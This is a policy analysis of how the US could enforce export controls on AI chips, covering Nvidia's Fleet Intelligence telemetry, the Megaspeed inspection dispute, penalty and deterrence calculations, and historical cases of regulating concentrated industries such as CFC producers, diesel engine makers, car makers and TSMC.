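The FAA's response to Boeing's problems would also be hard to copy for chips. The FAA could inspect each new MAX because Boeing built only hundreds a year, but Nvidia ships millions of data-centre chips. Aviation also has strong regulators outside the US. China grounded the MAX two days before the FAA did, and European regulators did their own review before letting it fly again. The Chip Security Act would not give BIS any comparable foreign partner.

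### What Fleet Intelligence measures

Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence in 2025 as optional software for monitoring its chips, and made it generally available in May 2026, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). Customers install a small open-source program on their servers. It collects telemetry (data on the chips' condition and settings) and sends it to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. The program can't change how the chips work or shut them down.

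*Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Nvidia originally promoted its Fleet Intelligence software for showing customers where their chips are, monitoring the machines' health, and checking the chips' integrity with cryptography. The software is free. The version Nvidia showed before release estimated location from reply delays, but TecnoAndroid notes that the company has not explained how it will verify location for a BIS audit.

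The strength of the evidence also depends on the chip's age. Fleet Intelligence supports Nvidia's Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, but provides cryptographic attestation only for the two newer ones. This leaves out the H100 and H200, which are Hopper chips. An H100 can sign an attestation, so the limit seems to be in the service, not the chip. Until Nvidia changes this, an auditor checking Hopper chips would have to put more trust in software on a machine that the customer controls. That software is open source, so outside experts can examine what it collects, but a dishonest customer could also modify it to send false data.

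On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia will also keep visiting customers' sites. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the announcement as a shift from the company's past opposition to tighter controls.

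The requirement does not cover many possible routes for diversion, including distributors, universities and companies that use the chips themselves. Nvidia did not give a start date. It also has not disclosed enforcement procedures or penalties, according to TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators that some customers or countries might not accept the software, according to Mollman and Feldman's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

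Some sellers are willing to use the software. Richard Rudometkin, of the American server supplier International Computer Concepts, told Martin that his company would promise to do so if this helped customers in Malaysia get approval. He also worried that new checks could slow sales to honest buyers who had already passed screening. Customers who hope for faster approval have a reason to install the software, but they are probably not the ones most likely to divert chips.

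Nvidia says that Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips, but it does not say how many are outside the United States. Epoch AI's figures imply that Nvidia had shipped about 10 million AI chips by late 2025, so the service would cover around 1% of them. Coverage could be higher among non-US neoclouds. If all the covered chips belonged to these companies, coverage would be about 10% if they held 1 million Nvidia chips in total, and about a third if they held 300,000. Both totals are illustrative. Nvidia could settle this by publishing how many chips each group of customers has bought and how many of those report to the service.

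### The blocked inspections at Megaspeed

Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that Nvidia had investigated shipments to Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud provider, and that Megaspeed had blocked some site inspections. Servers often stay in boxes at a data centre for weeks or months before anyone sets them up. Nvidia eventually came to believe that Megaspeed "didn't want us to look at all the boxes", he said, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, then put Megaspeed on a list of companies Nvidia would not sell to.

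The allegation that Megaspeed smuggled chips is unproven. Huang said that Nvidia had found no proof of it. The Justice Department is still investigating, and an official there told *Newsweek* (Mollman and Feldman) that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. BIS put Megaspeed on the Entity List because of a "significant risk" of diversion and did not say that any had occurred, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). Alibaba, which owns one of the other six companies that BIS listed, denies that its subsidiary diverted restricted chips and plans to challenge the listing, according to Eastern Eye's *US blacklists Megaspeed at centre of Nvidia scandal*.

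It isn't clear how much the blocked inspections contributed to Nvidia's decision to bar Megaspeed, because a US request for sales records may have had as much influence. US authorities opened their investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia barred the company the next month, according to *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (Qazinform, 2026). *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Nvidia describes the ban as voluntary because BIS had neither listed Megaspeed nor formally told Nvidia that it needed a licence to supply the company.

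In November 2025, five months after the ban, Huang said in an interview that Nvidia had found "no diversion" of its chips to China. Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony* reports that he told senators this reflected the company's investigations at the time. But an inspector who can open only some of the boxes may miss a diversion if the servers are missing from the boxes that stayed closed. A seller that reports a clean inspection should also report how much it was allowed to inspect.

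The case also raises doubts about who was responsible inside Nvidia. Gioino cites a House committee's Republican majority, which said Huang could not recall or did not know what checks Nvidia had made on Megaspeed. Lawmakers said Huang described Teter as responsible for export compliance, but Teter told them he was not. Huang also acknowledged an affair with a former Megaspeed executive that he had not reported to Nvidia's board.

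Nvidia has since created a board committee on national security and export controls and the post of chief compliance officer, who will report to both Huang and the board. Reporting directly to the board is an improvement, but everyone in this arrangement still works for Nvidia or its shareholders. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang said that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and promised to share information with the government.

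### What an outside auditor would need to see

According to *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of lying when he said he had counted every one of Megaspeed's chips. A total count isn't enough for outsiders to settle the dispute. They would need each chip's serial number, the date someone saw it, and a list of the boxes that nobody opened.

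An auditor would need similar detail to rely on Fleet Intelligence, preferably with a second source for each kind of record.

| What the auditor needs | What it could reveal | Possible second source |
|---|---|---|
| Serial numbers of all covered chips sold | Chips that never reported | Server makers and customs records |
| Original signed replies and their timing | Errors or changes in Nvidia's summaries | The auditor's own landmark servers |
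| Every failed check and how Nvidia resolved it | Alarms that Nvidia dismissed too easily | Repair records and site visits |
| Software code and procedures for issuing keys | Ways to produce a false reply | An independent security laboratory |
| Every refused or partial inspection | Customers or boxes that nobody checked | The customer and the delivery company |

The list of chips sold may be the most important record for an auditor. Suppose Nvidia sold a cloud company 20,000 chips and 19,000 of them reported correctly for a year. An auditor who saw only the data from Fleet Intelligence would see no problems. With the sales list, the auditor would know to ask about the other 1,000, which might be spares, still in boxes, or missing.

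If the auditor ran its own landmark servers, it could test the replies without going through Nvidia's cloud service. It would still rely partly on Nvidia, which makes the chips and controls how they prove their identity. Deliberate forgery by Nvidia seems much less likely than a failure to follow up missing chips, so the auditor should probably spend most of its time on sales records, unexplained failures and random visits. A treaty inspector who distrusted the US government as well as Nvidia would have to weigh the risks differently.

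The auditor also needs to be independent of the seller and its customers. As in the Gujarat experiment, BIS could assign auditors at random and pay them from a common fund. A fee of $10 on each of a million exported chips would raise $10 million, enough for 400 visits at an illustrative $25,000 each. Sales contracts would also have to let these auditors open every box.

BIS could then keep its own officers for the hardest cases. A rule could require sellers and auditors to tell BIS within three days when a customer refused an inspection, and to pause further deliveries until someone had seen the chips. This would give the government a chance to look before anyone could move the chips far. A refusal would not count as proof of smuggling, since the customer might be protecting another client's equipment.

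## Why few producers can make enforcement easier

BIS has few inspectors, but they would have fewer firms and designs to examine when a handful of companies design nearly all AI chips. A correction by one producer can reach every chip it sells afterwards. Large producers can also pay heavy penalties and have a lot to lose, and each has rivals who understand the technology well enough to notice and report a violation. These advantages apply to producers, but most smuggling happens after the producer has sold the chip.

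### The cost of inspecting 3 firms and 300

Some of the cost of inspection depends on the number of firms. Inspectors have to learn how each firm stores its keys, keeps its records and checks its quality, and this takes about as long for a firm with one product as for a firm with ten. The rest depends on the number of designs, because each design needs its own review. If N firms sell M different designs, and inspectors spend F on each firm and D on each design, the total cost is:

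C = N·F + M·D

The table assumes, purely for illustration, that F is $2 million a year and D is $3 million.

| Industry | Cost of checking firms | Cost of checking designs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 firms with 4 designs each | $6 million | $36 million | $42 million |
| 3 firms with 100 designs each | $6 million | $900 million | $906 million |
| 300 firms sharing 12 designs | $600 million | $36 million | $636 million |
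| 300 firms with 1 design each | $600 million | $900 million | $1,500 million |

Inspecting 300 firms with one design each costs about 36 times as much as inspecting three firms with four designs each. The number of firms explains only part of that gap, since inspecting three firms with 100 designs each would still cost $906 million. The AI chip industry is probably closest to the first row, although the cost could rise considerably if each minor variant of a chip needed a full review.

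Developing a location check would also cost less in total with fewer chip designers. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, a think-tank analysis, estimates that a firmware update at a company like Nvidia would cost under $1 million. At that price, three designers would spend less than $3 million in total on firmware, while 300 could spend up to $300 million. The designers could share the landmark servers, so the cost of the servers would be about the same in either case.

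Having few producers does not make checking chip owners cheaper. If the covered chips are at 4,000 foreign sites and a visit costs $25,000, visiting each site once would cost $100 million, whether three designers or 300 had sold the chips. That is more than twice the cost of inspecting the producers when there are three designers.

BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in the 2025 fiscal year, according to Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement*. This was a large increase on earlier years, but the checks covered every kind of controlled product, and their total is less than half of the 4,000 visits in the example. BIS must also now watch more kinds of firm. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a legal alert, advises data-centre operators as well as exporters and fabricators to review their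 procedures in response to the November rule.

Having few producers also makes flaws easier to correct. If a laboratory finds a flaw in Nvidia's location check, Nvidia can fix the firmware once and put the new version in every chip it ships from then on. With 300 designers, the regulator would have to get fixes from 300 firms, some with no security team. But chips already sold get the fix only if their owners install it, and a smuggler who has taken 500 chips to Shenzhen has no reason to. Nvidia could force the update only if the chips stopped working without it, which would bring back the dispute over kill switches.

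### When a violation pays

In 1968 the economist Gary Becker proposed treating crime as a choice like any other, in which people compare what they expect to gain with what they expect to lose. If g is the gain from a violation, p the probability of punishment and f the penalty, the violation does not pay when:

p·f > g

Raising p usually costs a government money, for example to hire more investigators, whereas raising f costs it very little. High fines can therefore replace some inspections, as long as violators can pay them.

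Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell, who developed the theory further, asked how large the penalty should be. If a violation does harm h and is punished with probability p, a penalty of h/p makes the expected penalty equal to the harm. With a 25% chance of punishment, the penalty would have to be four times the harm.

Suppose a seller gains 60% of the price on an illegal sale, and the penalty is twice the price. On a $10 million sale, the gain is $6 million and the penalty is $20 million. On average, the seller loses money if the probability of punishment exceeds 6/20, or 30%. The table shows how this threshold changes with the amount the seller would actually lose.

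| What the seller would lose | Multiple of the sale price | Probability needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| A penalty of twice the price | 2 | More than 30% |
| The same penalty, plus the money from the sale | 3 | More than 20% |
| A penalty of four times the price | 4 | More than 15% |
| All the assets of a shell company that owns a tenth of the price | 0.1 | No probability is high enough |

The last row is the main reason concentration helps. Nvidia could pay a fine of twice the price of almost any single sale, but a fine would not deter a shell company with no money left, even if it were certain to be caught. Prison can still deter the people behind the company, but only if US prosecutors can reach them.

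Large producers also tend to gain less from diversion. When demand for chips exceeds supply, Nvidia can sell the same chip to a lawful buyer, so it gains from selling to a suspicious customer only whatever extra that customer would pay. If that premium were 5% of the price, a 2.5% chance of a penalty of twice the price would cancel it out. A smuggler has no comparable lawful sale to make instead. But Nvidia would gain more from diversion if it had chips it could not sell elsewhere.

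The chance of catching someone also depends on who broke the rule. Tests on a few products can expose a producer, as in the Volkswagen case, but a distributor who diverts a shipment leaves much less evidence. In its estimate of smuggling, Epoch AI assumes that about a quarter is detected, which is below the 30% threshold, and detection does not always lead to punishment. If half of the detected cases ended in the maximum penalty, p would be 12.5%, and the penalty would have to exceed 4.8 times the price.

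These calculations assume that violators know the odds and care only about the average result. Real violators act on the odds they believe in. A cautious executive facing prison may be deterred at well below 30%, while a smuggler who is sure of his methods may not be deterred at 50%.

### The penalties in US law

The U.S. Code's *Penalties* section of the Export Control Reform Act caps the civil penalty for each violation at $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Inflation adjustments had raised the fixed amount to $374,474 by January 2025, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Penalties* page. The amount did not rise in 2026 because a lapse in government funding left the White House Office of Management and Budget without the price data it needed, according to the office's *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*. Baker McKenzie's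 *US inflation adjustment for federal civil monetary penalties nixed for 2026* confirms that the cancellation covers export-control penalties.

At $30,000 per H100, the fixed amount exceeds twice the price only for sales of six chips or fewer. But it applies separately to each violation, so it can add up for a firm that makes many small shipments. An Ohio maker of canning equipment agreed to pay $1 million over exports to Russia, nearly four times the goods' value of about $265,000, according to Mondaq's *BIS Settlement Highlights Russia Export Control Risks For EAR99 Items*.

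The maximum criminal fine of $1 million would hardly matter on a large chip sale. But individuals can go to prison, and a convicted person or company must also forfeit property that comes from the gross proceeds of the violation. If the government recovered all the money from the sale and imposed the maximum civil penalty, the seller would lose three times the price, as in the second row of the table.

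BIS can also revoke a firm's licences or deny its export privileges. A denial order bars the firm from any transaction covered by US export rules, and bars anyone else from taking part in an export transaction with it. Such an order would hurt a chip designer with customers worldwide much more than most fines, if the government were willing to impose it. A small reseller has less to lose, because its owners may be able to start again under another name.

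A large company can also lose political influence. In 2025 Nvidia led the lobbying that kept the Gain AI Act, which would have given American companies first claim on its chips, out of the annual defence bill. A year later, with Nvidia under pressure over Megaspeed, congressional leaders agreed to include three measures that would restrict sales to China. In *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, Eastland presents such proposals as a sign of how far Washington has soured on the company.

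The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sometimes imposes the maximum penalty. In 2021 and 2022 Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking equipment, sent machines through South Korea to a restricted company in China without the required licence. BIS valued the shipments at about $126 million, and the company paid twice that, $252 million. Peters (2026) told Congress in *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* that this was the second-largest penalty BIS had ever imposed on its own.

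Most of the money BIS collects through civil penalties comes from a few large firms. In the 2025 fiscal year it completed 53 administrative cases with total penalties of about $108 million, and the chip-design software firm Cadence accounted for $95 million of that. The other 52 cases averaged about $250,000. This fits the theory that a government can collect large sums only from firms that have them, though Cadence's violations may also have been more serious.

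Even so, officials who enforce the law consider its penalties too low. David Peters, who heads enforcement at BIS, said they were "not enough to punish and deter bad actors" and noted that violations of the rules on arms exports can cost about $1.2 million each. His superior, Jeffrey Kessler, said in July that too many businesses had treated export controls as "a cost of doing business", according to Mondaq's *Export Controls Are Entering A New Era*.

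Republican congressman Keith Self introduced a bill to raise the maximum penalty to $1.2 million or four times the transaction value, according to his office's *Congressman Keith Self Introduces Bill to Strengthen Enforcement of U.S. Export Control* (2025). The U.S. Senate's *ECRA Penalty Increase Act* would make the same change. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved Self's bill 44 to 0 in April 2026, according to *To amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018* (2025) on WTFVote, an unofficial tracker. For large chip sales, the higher multiple matters much more than the higher fixed amount, because it would cut the threshold in the example from 30% to 15%.

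The administration has also asked Congress to raise BIS's enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million and add 370 enforcement staff. In Becker's terms, the bill would raise the punishment (f), and the larger budget would raise the probability of conviction (p). The budget increase is likely to matter more for smugglers with few assets.

### Rivals as informants

A chip designer's rivals can buy its products, and they have engineers who know how to test them. If a simple command could turn off Nvidia's location check, AMD could probably discover this sooner than BIS. AMD would also have a reason to report it, especially if Nvidia was winning customers who disliked being tracked. With only a few producers, each can study the others closely.

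Rival producers are less useful for reporting diversion. AMD can examine an Nvidia chip but can't see which boxes have disappeared from a warehouse in Malaysia. Competing resellers are more likely to know, since they may have lost the order to the smuggler. A producer will also hesitate to report a violation that it is committing itself.

### The phase-out of CFCs

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once standard in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and foam. They destroy the ozone layer, so in 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to limit how much each country could produce and import. Millions of people and businesses used CFCs, but few companies made them. The United States had five producers, including DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's supply.

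EPA gave each CFC producer an allowance based on its 1986 output, then cut the allowances over time. It also regulated some uses, but it did not need to visit every repair shop to know that the supply of new CFCs was falling.

World consumption fell from about 1.1 million tonnes in 1986 to about 110,000 tonnes in 2001, according to UN figures that weight each chemical by the damage it does to ozone. The treaty defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports. Imports and exports cancel out worldwide, so production also fell by roughly 90%. Richer countries had to end production by 1996, except for essential uses such as asthma inhalers and for supplies to developing countries, which had until 2010.

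Compliance was good but not perfect. Russia told the other parties in 1995 that it would miss the deadline, and it stopped production at the end of 2000 after foreign donors paid for the closures. In 1999 the treaty's fund agreed to pay China $150 million and India $82 million to close their CFC plants in stages. China closed most of its remaining capacity in 2007, more than two years early. Governments could negotiate these closures because there were few plants, but they could not have made similar deals with every owner of an old refrigerator.

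Concentration was one reason for the success. Another was that DuPont and other large producers expected to sell the substitutes, so they stood to benefit from a ban that applied to everyone. A chip designer has no comparable product to sell in place of diverted chips.

Smuggling began once CFCs became scarce and expensive in rich countries. Millions of cars still had air conditioners that used them, and factories in Russia, and later in China and India, could supply them cheaply. Some traders labelled new CFCs as recycled, because the limits did not cover recycled material. The illegal trade in the mid-1990s was estimated at around 20,000 tonnes a year, which was a serious problem for customs officers but less than 2% of what the world had used in 1986. American chemical companies, which were losing sales of substitutes to the smugglers, informed the government about the trade and pressed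 it to act.

A later violation involved illegal production of one chemical, CFC-11. In 2018 Stephen Montzka, an atmospheric scientist at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, and his colleagues reported that CFC-11 emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year after 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. Other scientists traced roughly half of the increase to eastern China, where investigators found foam makers using illegal CFC-11. Emissions fell after the discovery. The treaty had dealt with the known producers, but small hidden factories could still make the chemical.

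Hidden factories are a much smaller worry for advanced chips, which depend on equipment and skills that very few companies have. But Ansari warns that the period in which concentrated manufacturing makes hardware rules practical is getting shorter. Diverted chips also leave no trace comparable to the CFC-11 that regulators detected by measuring the air.

The larger difference is that the CFC rules aimed to cut production, while chip rules are meant to let production continue and keep the chips away from certain users. CFCs that were never made could not be released, but controlling chip producers does not limit the harm in the same way. Even as the total supply of CFCs shrank, smugglers found plenty to sell. The CFC case is therefore good evidence that a government can get a required feature into nearly every new chip through a few producers, but weak evidence that this would stop smuggling.

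### The diesel engine settlements of 1998

The makers of heavy diesel engines were also few, rich and well known to the regulator, and the government accused nearly all of them of breaking the same rule. In October 1998, Caterpillar, Cummins, Detroit Diesel, Mack, Navistar, Renault and Volvo settled claims that they had sold engines with defeat devices. Together the seven companies had 95% of the US market, according to the Department of Justice's *DOJ, EPA Announce One Billion Dollar Settlement with Diesel Engine Industry* (1998).

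The government alleged that software in about 1.3 million engines kept emissions within the limit during EPA's 20-minute test and switched off the controls in normal highway driving. Highway emissions of nitrogen oxides were then up to three times the limit. The government estimated the excess for 1998 alone at 1.3 million tons, or 6% of all nitrogen oxide emissions from vehicles and industry. The companies denied breaking the law. A Caterpillar vice-president said its engines had "always been in compliance", according to DieselNet, and Navistar said it had settled to avoid an argument with EPA.

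Having only seven companies to watch did not help EPA discover the problem, which its official test did not reveal. The investigation began only in 1997, when EPA tested one company's engine. After that, concentration helped a great deal. Within about a year, investigators had expanded the case from one engine to seven companies and negotiated remedies that covered almost the whole market. With 300 engine makers, they would probably have had to choose a few to pursue.

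Rivals don't seem to have helped, though each company could have bought a competitor's engine and measured its emissions on the road. If the allegations were right, a company that reported a rival would have drawn attention to its own engines. Competition may have spread the practice, because running the emission controls at full strength tends to use more fuel, and a maker that did so alone would have lost customers. A market with few producers therefore gives a regulator useful informants only if at least one major producer complies.

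The settlement was large, but only a small part of it was a fine:

| Part of the settlement | Amount |
|---|---|
| Civil penalties | $83.4 million |
| Cleaner new engines, changes to old ones, recalls and new tests | More than $850 million |
| Environmental projects, including research on cleaner engines | $109.5 million |

The civil penalties come to about $64 per engine. If a maker gained more than that on each engine, for example by offering better fuel economy than it lawfully could, the fine alone would not have deterred it even if it had been certain to get caught. The Clean Air Act allowed fines of up to about $25,000 per engine at the time, so the theoretical maximum was over $30 billion. Fines anywhere near that would have put the companies out of business. The $850 million had more effect on their incentives, but it included work on cleaner engines that they would have needed to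 do eventually.

Large penalties did not stop other vehicle makers from cheating either. In 1995, General Motors settled a case over devices that defeated emission controls in about 500,000 Cadillacs. Honda and Ford settled similar claims in June 1998, and Volkswagen's fraud came later. A big company with a lot to lose may still cheat if it thinks nobody will test its products outside the laboratory.

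The remedies worked best on engines that were not yet built. The companies agreed to cut emissions from new engines substantially by the end of 1998 and to go beyond the legal requirements by October 2002. New engines also had to pass extra tests designed to catch defeat devices. The government expected the settlement to cut total nitrogen oxide emissions from diesel engines by a third as of 2003.

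Engines already on the road were harder to fix. Transport Topics' *EPA Fines Engine Makers* reported that the deal included no engine recalls, although the Justice Department's announcement mentioned recalls of some pickup trucks. For most of the older engines, the makers had to reduce emissions only when someone rebuilt the engine, so the timing depended on thousands of truck owners. Similarly, if Nvidia reached a settlement over a faulty location check, it could correct its new chips quickly, but older chips would improve only as their owners installed the update.

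## Why few producers can make enforcement harder

A government that regulates only a few producers also has few alternatives to them. If Nvidia tells the Commerce Department that it can't have a location check ready by the deadline, the department has few other companies to ask. If Nvidia then misses the deadline, an order to stop selling would halt sales by the company that designed about two-thirds of the AI computing power in use.

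A producer can gain leverage over its regulator in four ways. For each, the table lists evidence that would suggest it is happening and a more innocent explanation that an investigator would have to rule out.

| Source of leverage | Evidence for it | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The regulator depends on the firm for technical information | The regulator accepts a claim it can't check, and the claim later proves false | The firm made an honest forecast and got it wrong |
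| Few rivals can show what is feasible | Every major firm calls a target impossible until an outsider meets it | The outsider makes a simpler product |
| The government can't afford to halt the firm's sales | The regulator spares the firm a penalty that it imposes on smaller ones | The violation was less serious, or harder to prove |
| The firm can influence the rule | Officials weaken the rule after lobbying, without new evidence | Officials already preferred the weaker rule |

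Regulators still need to listen to producers, because nobody else knows the chips as well. Expert advice comes with data that others can check, such as how long an H100 takes to sign a reply. Improper influence relies on other things the firm can offer or withhold, such as donations or investment. One test is whether the argument would still persuade an official if it came from an engineer with no stake in the outcome. Self-interested advice can still be right, as American car makers partly were when they fought the emission limits of 1970.

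### The 90% cuts in the 1970 Clean Air Act

General Motors, Ford and Chrysler made most of the cars sold in the United States in 1970. In 1969 the Justice Department had sued the four largest car makers for allegedly conspiring to delay pollution controls. The companies had shared pollution research since 1953 and described this as ordinary cooperation, according to The Pop History Dig, a history website. They settled under a court order that barred them from sharing research on emission controls.

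On 31 December 1970 Congress amended the Clean Air Act to require cuts of at least 90% in new cars' emissions, by the 1975 model year for hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide and by the 1976 model year for nitrogen oxides. Congress based these targets on health data, so it didn't have to ask the car makers how much they could achieve. Federal figures cited at a later U.S. Senate hearing put the cuts needed for healthy air at 99% for hydrocarbons and 92.5% for carbon monoxide. Car makers testified that the law would force them to shut down, according to *Clean Air Act of 1970* by the Cry Wolf Project, an advocacy group that collects such warnings.

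The law let EPA suspend the 1975 limits for one year if a company had tried in good faith to meet them and could show that the technology wasn't available. EPA also had to find that a delay was essential to the public interest, and to consider a feasibility study by the National Academy of Sciences. Five companies, including the Big Three, applied for a suspension in spring 1972.

EPA gathered results from 500 test cars, 116 of them run by makers of catalysts and similar devices. Only one car had met the limits, and none had covered the 50,000 miles over which a car had to keep meeting them, according to *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), in which the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, reviewed EPA's decision. EPA complained that companies often did not describe the car or fuel they had tested and seldom explained why a test had gone badly.

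EPA had to estimate what the cars would emit later in life:

emissions at 50,000 miles = emissions at 4,000 miles × deterioration factor

A factor above 1 means the controls get worse with use. The National Academy used 2.5. With that factor, a car that emitted 0.2 grams of hydrocarbons per mile at 4,000 miles would emit 0.5 grams at 50,000 and exceed the limit of 0.41. EPA used about 0.8 for Ford, which would put the same car at 0.16 grams, well within the limit. EPA never explained why Ford's cars should get cleaner with age. General Motors had not tested any cars with the type of catalytic converter that EPA considered best, so EPA calculated how General Motors cars without converters would perform with them, mostly from other companies' results.

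EPA refused the suspensions in May 1972. In February 1973 the court ruled that EPA had not shown that its predictions were reliable and sent the case back for another decision. The judges declined to order the suspension themselves, according to ELR's *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), a legal summary.

This is good evidence that EPA depended on the producers for information, but not that they hid any. The judges found that the companies had submitted all the data that existed. Vinsel argues in *Establishing the State of the Art* that the ban on sharing research had created an "information vacuum". Separate research programmes can give a regulator independent results to compare, but in this case each company also knew less.

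### A shutdown nobody would order

If the big three had missed the 1975 limits, EPA could in theory have stopped them from selling cars. The D.C. Circuit wrote that this power "would undoubtedly never be exercised", because about one in seven American jobs depended on car production.

The judges also saw that this leverage could penalise the company that tried hardest. Ford seemed to be ahead of General Motors. If General Motors failed in 1974, EPA would probably relax the limits to a level General Motors could meet. Ford would already have prepared to make cars that cost more and ran less smoothly, and would have to sell them against General Motors cars without those drawbacks. EPA could have let the slowest of 30 equal car makers fail, but with only three it had to set limits the slowest could meet, which gave the others less reason to get ahead.

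There were other reasons besides leverage to doubt EPA's decision. The National Academy estimated that a one-year delay would add little pollution because the 1974 limits were already fairly strict. The judges concluded that wrongly refusing a delay would do more harm than wrongly granting one.

### Honda's engine as independent evidence

By early 1973 EPA's own tests had shown that cars from two small Japanese companies, Honda and Mazda, could meet the 1975 limits for 50,000 miles. Honda's engine didn't need a catalytic converter. It had a small chamber beside each cylinder, where a spark lit a fuel-rich mixture. The flame spread to a much leaner mixture in the cylinder, which burned more completely and left less carbon monoxide and unburned fuel. Mazda burned off the leftover pollutants in a hot chamber in the exhaust.

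Honda had much less to lose from a new kind of engine than the American companies, which had invested billions of dollars in existing ones. But its cars were small, and a heavy American car burns more fuel per mile. Honda answered part of this objection by fitting its system to a full-size Chevrolet Impala, which met the hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide limits when EPA tested it later in 1973. The Impala had few miles on it, though, and the test didn't show that General Motors could convert its factories in two years. Detroit could no longer claim that the limits were technically impossible, but it could still argue that it needed more time.

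A chip regulator may find it harder to get this kind of evidence. A rival can show that its own chips are able to report their location, but only Nvidia can sign firmware for Nvidia's chips. The independent demonstration on H100s helps because it used functions Nvidia had already built into them.

### The delays and what they achieved

On 11 April 1973 William Ruckelshaus, who ran EPA, gave carmakers another year to meet new emission limits. Time reported that he also set interim limits. Ford had proposed 1.6 grams of hydrocarbons and 19 grams of carbon monoxide per mile, roughly half the 1974 limits. Ruckelshaus chose 1.5 and 15 for most of the country and stricter limits for California. The national interim limits were still about four times as high as the ones he had postponed, but they were low enough that most new American cars had catalytic converters in the 1975 model year.

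By March 1975 the companies were seeking another one-year suspension for 1977 models, according to a *Science* article reprinted in the Congressional Record (1975). EPA granted it, and Congress moved the dates again in 1977. The dates in the table come from Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007), in *Innovation and Technology Policy*.

| Pollutant | Original model year | Final model year | Change in the limit |
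|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 1975 | 1980 | None |
| Carbon monoxide | 1975 | 1981 | None |
| Nitrogen oxides | 1976 | 1981 | From 0.4 to 1.0 grams per mile |

Carmakers gained five or six more years to comply and a weaker limit on nitrogen oxides. Lobbying was one cause, and another was the oil crisis of 1973–74, which had made Congress worry much more about fuel economy.

Carmakers delayed the limits, but the limits still changed almost every new car. Catalyst makers, rather than car companies, led the development of the three-way converter, which removes all three pollutants and let cars meet the 1981 limits. Jacobsen, Sallee and colleagues found in *Regulating Untaxable Externalities* that new American vehicles' emissions per mile have fallen by more than 99% since federal standards began in 1967.

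### Why catalytic converters succeeded sooner than airbags

The same companies resisted airbags much more successfully. Gerard and Lave (2007), in *Experiments in technology forcing*, compare the 1970 emission limits with the Transportation Department's 1969 airbag mandate. EPA got catalytic converters into cars within a few years, while airbags did not become compulsory for nearly 20 years. Gerard and Lave attribute the difference to politics and the way each agency implemented its rule, not to cost or technical difficulty.

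The main difference was who could postpone the deadline. As Lee and colleagues summarise the argument, the safety agency could delay its own standards, whereas EPA needed an Act of Congress for any delay beyond the limited suspensions the law allowed. Car makers therefore had more reason to take EPA's deadline seriously. Both agencies faced the same concentrated industry, so concentration alone can't explain why one did better.

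Lee and colleagues think Gerard and Lave pay too little attention to the technology. They argue that a company can introduce a device before it has a system that works well, and that developing such a system requires long collaboration with suppliers. The objection is fair, and two cases can't settle the matter. But the comparison suggests that a regulator can reduce producers' leverage by writing the deadline carefully, even if it can't make the industry less concentrated.

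### TSMC and the Huawei processor

TSMC has said it stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020 because of US sanctions. In 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart, found TSMC-made silicon inside Huawei's Ascend 910B AI processor. It matched a chip TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. Huawei had given its design to Sophgo, which passed it to TSMC, according to TechSpot's summary of a Reuters report based on unnamed sources. Sophgo has denied doing business with Huawei.

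TSMC told US officials about a suspicious order for a chip resembling the Huawei processor (Li, *TSMC flags potential Huawei chip violation to US, raising export control concerns*) and stopped shipments to Sophgo. By then, Huawei had allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips through front companies, according to CSIS. TSMC had the blueprints the whole time, but public confirmation came from an outside company that examined a Huawei processor in a laboratory. This is fairly strong evidence that the government depended on TSMC for information about what the company was making, but it isn't evidence that TSMC knew who the real customer was.

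In February 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, then the nominee to run BIS, called the case "a huge concern" at his Senate hearing. Two months later, people familiar with the investigation told Reuters that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more (The Japan Times, 2025). Since the maximum penalty is twice the value of the transactions, a $1 billion fine would imply illegal sales of at least $500 million. Cao (2025) noted that it was unclear how or when the case would end. Twenty months later, neither TSMC nor the government appears to have announced a penalty or a settlement.

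The delay could mean that TSMC is too important to punish. It dominates AI chip production, and a month before the Reuters report it had announced $100 billion of new investment in the United States. The South China Morning Post noted that the possible penalty came at a critical moment, just after President Trump had put a 32% tariff on Taiwanese imports. The delay could also mean that investigators can't show that TSMC should have recognised the order. Nobody has published evidence that trade policy or TSMC's investments affected the inquiry.

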